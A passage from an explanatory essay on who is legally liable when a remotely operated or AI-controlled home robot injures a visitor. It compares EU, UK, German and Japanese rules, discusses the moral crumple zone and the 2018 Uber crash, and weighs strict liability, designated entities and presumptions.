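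In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, whose rules on disclosure and causation would have made some negligence claims involving AI easier. The Commission withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the EU already had a full rulebook in the AI Act. But the AI Act mainly aims to prevent harm, and a fine under it would not compensate the plumber for the wrist injury.

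### If the facts were different

The table shows how the likely defendants change with the cause of the accident. It assumes that the new product liability rules apply.

| What happened on the landing | Who may be liable | Importance of knowing who was in control |
|---|---|---|
| The contractor saw the plumber and turned anyway | The contractor, the maker if the contractor is in effect its employee, and the maker if a safe robot would have slowed down | High for a negligence claim, low for a claim about the missing safeguard |
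| The policy suddenly swung the arm out | The maker and the policy's supplier | High, unless a presumption helps |
| Two safe commands blended into an unsafe one | The maker, which chose the blending rule | Low, though the plumber needs evidence of how the rule worked |
| The video arrived a second late and the robot kept going | The maker | Low |
| An intruder used a security flaw | The intruder and the maker | Low for the claim against the maker |
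| The owner had covered a sensor with tape | The owner, and the maker if it should have foreseen this | Low |

The plumber's task is simpler if one company makes the robot, trains its policy and employs its operators, as 1X does with NEO. The claim is then against the same company whether the operator was careless or the policy was faulty. The plumber would still have to prove carelessness or a defect, because an accident can happen without either.

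### Remote drivers in Britain and Germany

Lawmakers have written more specific rules for road vehicles than for home robots. Under the UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle travels autonomously only if its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. So a car is not travelling autonomously if a remote employee is watching it and ready to take over, even if its software does all the steering.

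The Act also creates the role of "user-in-charge", a person who is in the vehicle and in a position to control it while an authorised self-driving feature is driving. The user-in-charge is immune from prosecution for most offences that arise from how the car drives. A remote operator can't claim this immunity because they are not in the car.

These rules, including the new immunity for the person sitting in a self-driving car, are not yet in force. The official text of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* marks them as prospective, and in 2025 the government said it planned to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027. Other parts of the Act have already started. Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force* explains that since January 1, 2026, the offence of tampering with a vehicle has covered self-driving equipment and its software. An intruder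 who alters this software may therefore already be committing the offence. Most of the rules on permits for automated passenger services followed on May 15, according to Digital Policy Alert.

British law on remote driving is unclear. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, proposed rules to the government in *Remote Driving* (2023), but they are not law. It recommended banning remote driving beyond the driver's line of sight unless the vehicle had a safety driver in it or the company had special permission. In the longer term, companies would need a licence. The remote driver would be responsible for driving well, and the company for safety matters beyond the driver's knowledge or control, such as a failing connection. Victims would receive compensation without having to prove fault.

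German law distinguishes between advising a vehicle and driving it. The Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021, requires a human "technical supervisor" for vehicles with an autonomous driving function. The supervisor can switch off the function and approve manoeuvres that the vehicle proposes, but doesn't steer. Remote driving comes under the Bundesministerium für Verkehr's *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (2025). It took effect on December 1, 2025, as a five-year trial, according to the law firm CMS's *Fernlenk-Verordnung ermöglicht teleoperiertes Fahren*.

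Whether a remote worker counts as a driver or a supervisor could decide who has the burden of proof over fault. Under the German Road Traffic Act, a driver is liable for injuries unless they prove that they were not at fault, and this would apply to a remote worker whom a court treated as the driver. A technical supervisor is not a driver, so an injured person would generally have to prove that the supervisor was at fault. If a vehicle hit someone after a remote worker's input, the log would need to record whether the worker had steered it or only approved its plan.

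The injured person may not need to sue the remote worker, because the keeper of the vehicle is liable for injuries caused by the vehicle's operation, even if the keeper is not at fault. The keeper is usually the person or company that runs the vehicle at its own expense. The main exceptions to this liability are force majeure and unauthorised use. If an intruder takes over the vehicle, the intruder is liable instead, unless the keeper's fault made the takeover possible.

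### When the operator is abroad

EU and British courts usually apply the law of the place where an injury happened, so the plumber would not normally need to rely on the law of the contractor's country. Collecting damages is harder, because a foreign court may have to enforce the judgment and the contractor may not be able to pay. A prosecutor might need another country's help even to question the contractor.

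The EU's product liability rules deal with part of this problem. If the robot's maker is outside the EU, the plumber can also claim from its importer or its authorised representative in the EU. If there is neither, the plumber can claim from a company that stores and ships the robots. The plumber has no such substitute to claim from if the robot was sound and a foreign operator used it carelessly.

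According to Digital Policy Alert, the Law Commission proposed banning remote driving from abroad until suitable international agreements were in place. A similar ban for robots would protect victims, but it would also end jobs like those of the workers in Manila who use robots to pick up dropped drinks in Japanese shops. A less strict rule would let companies use foreign operators if an insured local company accepted liability for their mistakes. This would protect the plumber just as well in a civil claim, but it would not help a prosecutor reach an operator who had hurt someone on purpose.

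### "Cybernetic avatars" in Japanese law

Japanese researchers have studied these questions as part of a government programme on "cybernetic avatars", which include robots and on-screen figures that stand in for a person. Nakano, Kanda and colleagues (2025), in *Cybernetic Avatars and Society*, conclude that an avatar is neither a natural person nor a legal person such as a company. The law can treat it only as an object, whether a person operates it remotely or it acts autonomously, so the avatar itself can't owe the plumber anything.

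Nakano and colleagues describe several ways to handle contracts that software makes. One borrows from Roman law, under which slaves could make contracts for their masters without being legal persons. Another treats the software's act as the act of whoever uses it, which would avoid the question of how much the software decided alone. This second approach works less well for an injury, because the contractor, the maker and the owner were all using the robot in some sense.

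Fumio Shimpo, who co-wrote the chapter, has proposed infrastructure that would authenticate the operator and the avatar separately and then certify the link between them, a step Shimpo calls "CA Notarisation". This would help the plumber find the contractor, but an authenticated operator might still have left the turn to the policy.

In June 2026, the law firm note *経済産業省による「AI利活用における民事責任の解釈適用に関する手引き」の公表* (Shirane and Yasuda, 2026) described new guidance from Japan's economy ministry on civil liability for the use of AI. The guidance separates AI that assists a person from AI that people rely on as a substitute for human work. A home robot's AI could switch between these roles within a minute, for example by helping the contractor grip the laundry and then walking the robot downstairs by itself. After an accident, investigators would need to know which role the AI had at the time.

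Japan's Product Liability Act covers manufactured movable things, so a robot with faulty software can be a defective product, but software alone generally can't. A plumber in Japan could bring a product liability claim against the robot's maker but would probably have to prove negligence to recover damages from the supplier of its control policy. In the EU, product liability rules would cover both companies.

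### The moral crumple zone

The person at the controls may be blamed for an accident even if they had little power to prevent it. Elish (2016), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. The operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and its pilots lost control. Much of the blame fell on the pilots, although years of automated flying had given them little practice for such an emergency.

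An avatar operator could easily end up in this position. The Japanese programme aims to let one person operate at least ten avatars on a single task by 2030. If one of the ten knocked someone over while the operator was attending to another, the log would correctly record the operator as the person in charge, but it might contain no record of the company that decided on ten robots per person.

Experiments on shared driving partly support the idea. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad and colleagues (2020) asked people about imaginary crashes in which a car with two drivers killed a pedestrian. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less.

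People therefore don't automatically blame the human. But the participants knew who had made each mistake, which people may not know after a real accident. The results also don't show that participants were unfair to the human, who had made a mistake too.

Beckers and colleagues (2022) tested Elish's concern more directly in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*. Their participants recognised that automation had made it harder for the driver to avoid the crash, but still blamed the driver most. Both experiments measured ordinary people's reactions to invented stories. A judge who has heard expert evidence might reach a different conclusion, so the findings are more relevant to juries and to companies deciding how to describe an accident to the press.

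In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The car's software had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the crash but failed to identify her as a pedestrian. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a phone. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, and Vasquez later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The NTSB found that Vasquez's distraction was the probable cause, but it also criticised how Uber assessed risks and supervised its drivers. Vasquez was partly a crumple zone, because the company's failures contributed to the crash but only the driver was charged. Vasquez still had some control, since an attentive driver could probably have avoided the crash.

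There is also a good case for holding operators responsible. Nakano and colleagues expect remote workers to treat customers worse than on-site workers do, because it is easier to ignore or insult someone from behind a screen. They add that this depends on how accountable and anonymous the workers are. An operator who could never face consequences would have less reason to look before turning a robot on a landing, and the company's safeguards may not stop one who wants to hurt somebody. Operators may also be the only people who can see that a session has become dangerous.

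These arguments support holding operators responsible only for what they could see and prevent. The Law Commission likewise recommends a defence for remote drivers so that they are not prosecuted for faults in the connection or equipment. A similar rule for home robots would punish a contractor who saw the plumber and turned the robot anyway, but not one whose video was delayed by a second. It would also give operators a reason to want detailed logs, since a record of the delay could clear them.

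### Paying victims when nobody can prove who was in control

Suppose the evidence suggests a 45 percent chance that a careless operator caused the plumber's fall, a 35 percent chance that a defective policy did and a 20 percent chance that an intruder did by using a security flaw. An English civil court generally requires claimants to show that their version is more likely than not to be true. If separate companies were responsible for the operator, the policy and the robot's security, the plumber could lose against all of them, even though one of them must be liable.

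Now suppose one company is responsible for both the policy and the security. The chance that it is liable rises to 55 percent, which would be enough if the court added the probabilities in this way. If it also employs the operator, the chance is 100 percent. Nobody has learned any more about who was in control, but the plumber's claim has gone from hopeless to certain. Lawmakers can produce much the same effect in several ways:

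| Approach | Who pays | What the victim must show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, as for German vehicle keepers | The keeper or its insurer | That the machine's operation caused the injury | The keeper may have had no real control |
| Designated entity, as in the UK's Automated Vehicles Act | Depends on the rules that accompany the designation | Depends on those rules | A duty to a regulator does not by itself compensate victims |
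| Evidential presumptions, as in the EU Directive | The maker or supplier, unless it rebuts the presumption | Enough to trigger the presumption | The victim may still face a long court case |

Strict liability helps the victim most, and governments can extend it to small machines. *Regelung für Schadensersatzansprüche bei Unfällen mit E-Rollern* (Hausding, 2026) describes a German government bill that would make the keepers of electric scooters liable so that injured people can claim more easily. But applying the vehicle rule unchanged to home robots could make owners pay for the mistakes of an operator and a control policy they never chose. Compulsory insurance would spread the cost, though owners would still pay the premiums.

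Naming a responsible entity gives regulators and victims a company to approach. Under the UK Act, an "authorised self-driving entity" must have a good reputation and enough money to meet its obligations. Compensation falls under a different law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, which makes the insurer pay when an automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. If a person was driving remotely, that rule does not apply, and the victim has to argue about who was in control. The Law Commission's no-fault proposal for remote driving would close this gap.

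Presumptions are fairer to a company that did nothing wrong, because it can use its records to defend itself, and they give companies a reason to keep good records. But presumptions give the victim less certainty, and the EU's don't cover a careless operator using a robot that has no defect.

For home robots, the best arrangement would probably be for the company that provides the remote operation to pay injured visitors first, through compulsory insurance, whether a human operator, an AI system or an intruder was moving the robot. This company chooses the operators and can require access to the logs. It could then recover the money from a negligent contractor, a software supplier or an owner who had taped over a sensor. Companies would object that they might have to pay for other people's mistakes, and small ones might struggle to afford the insurance. But the companies would then have to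 settle who was in control among themselves, using records that an injured visitor would have trouble obtaining.
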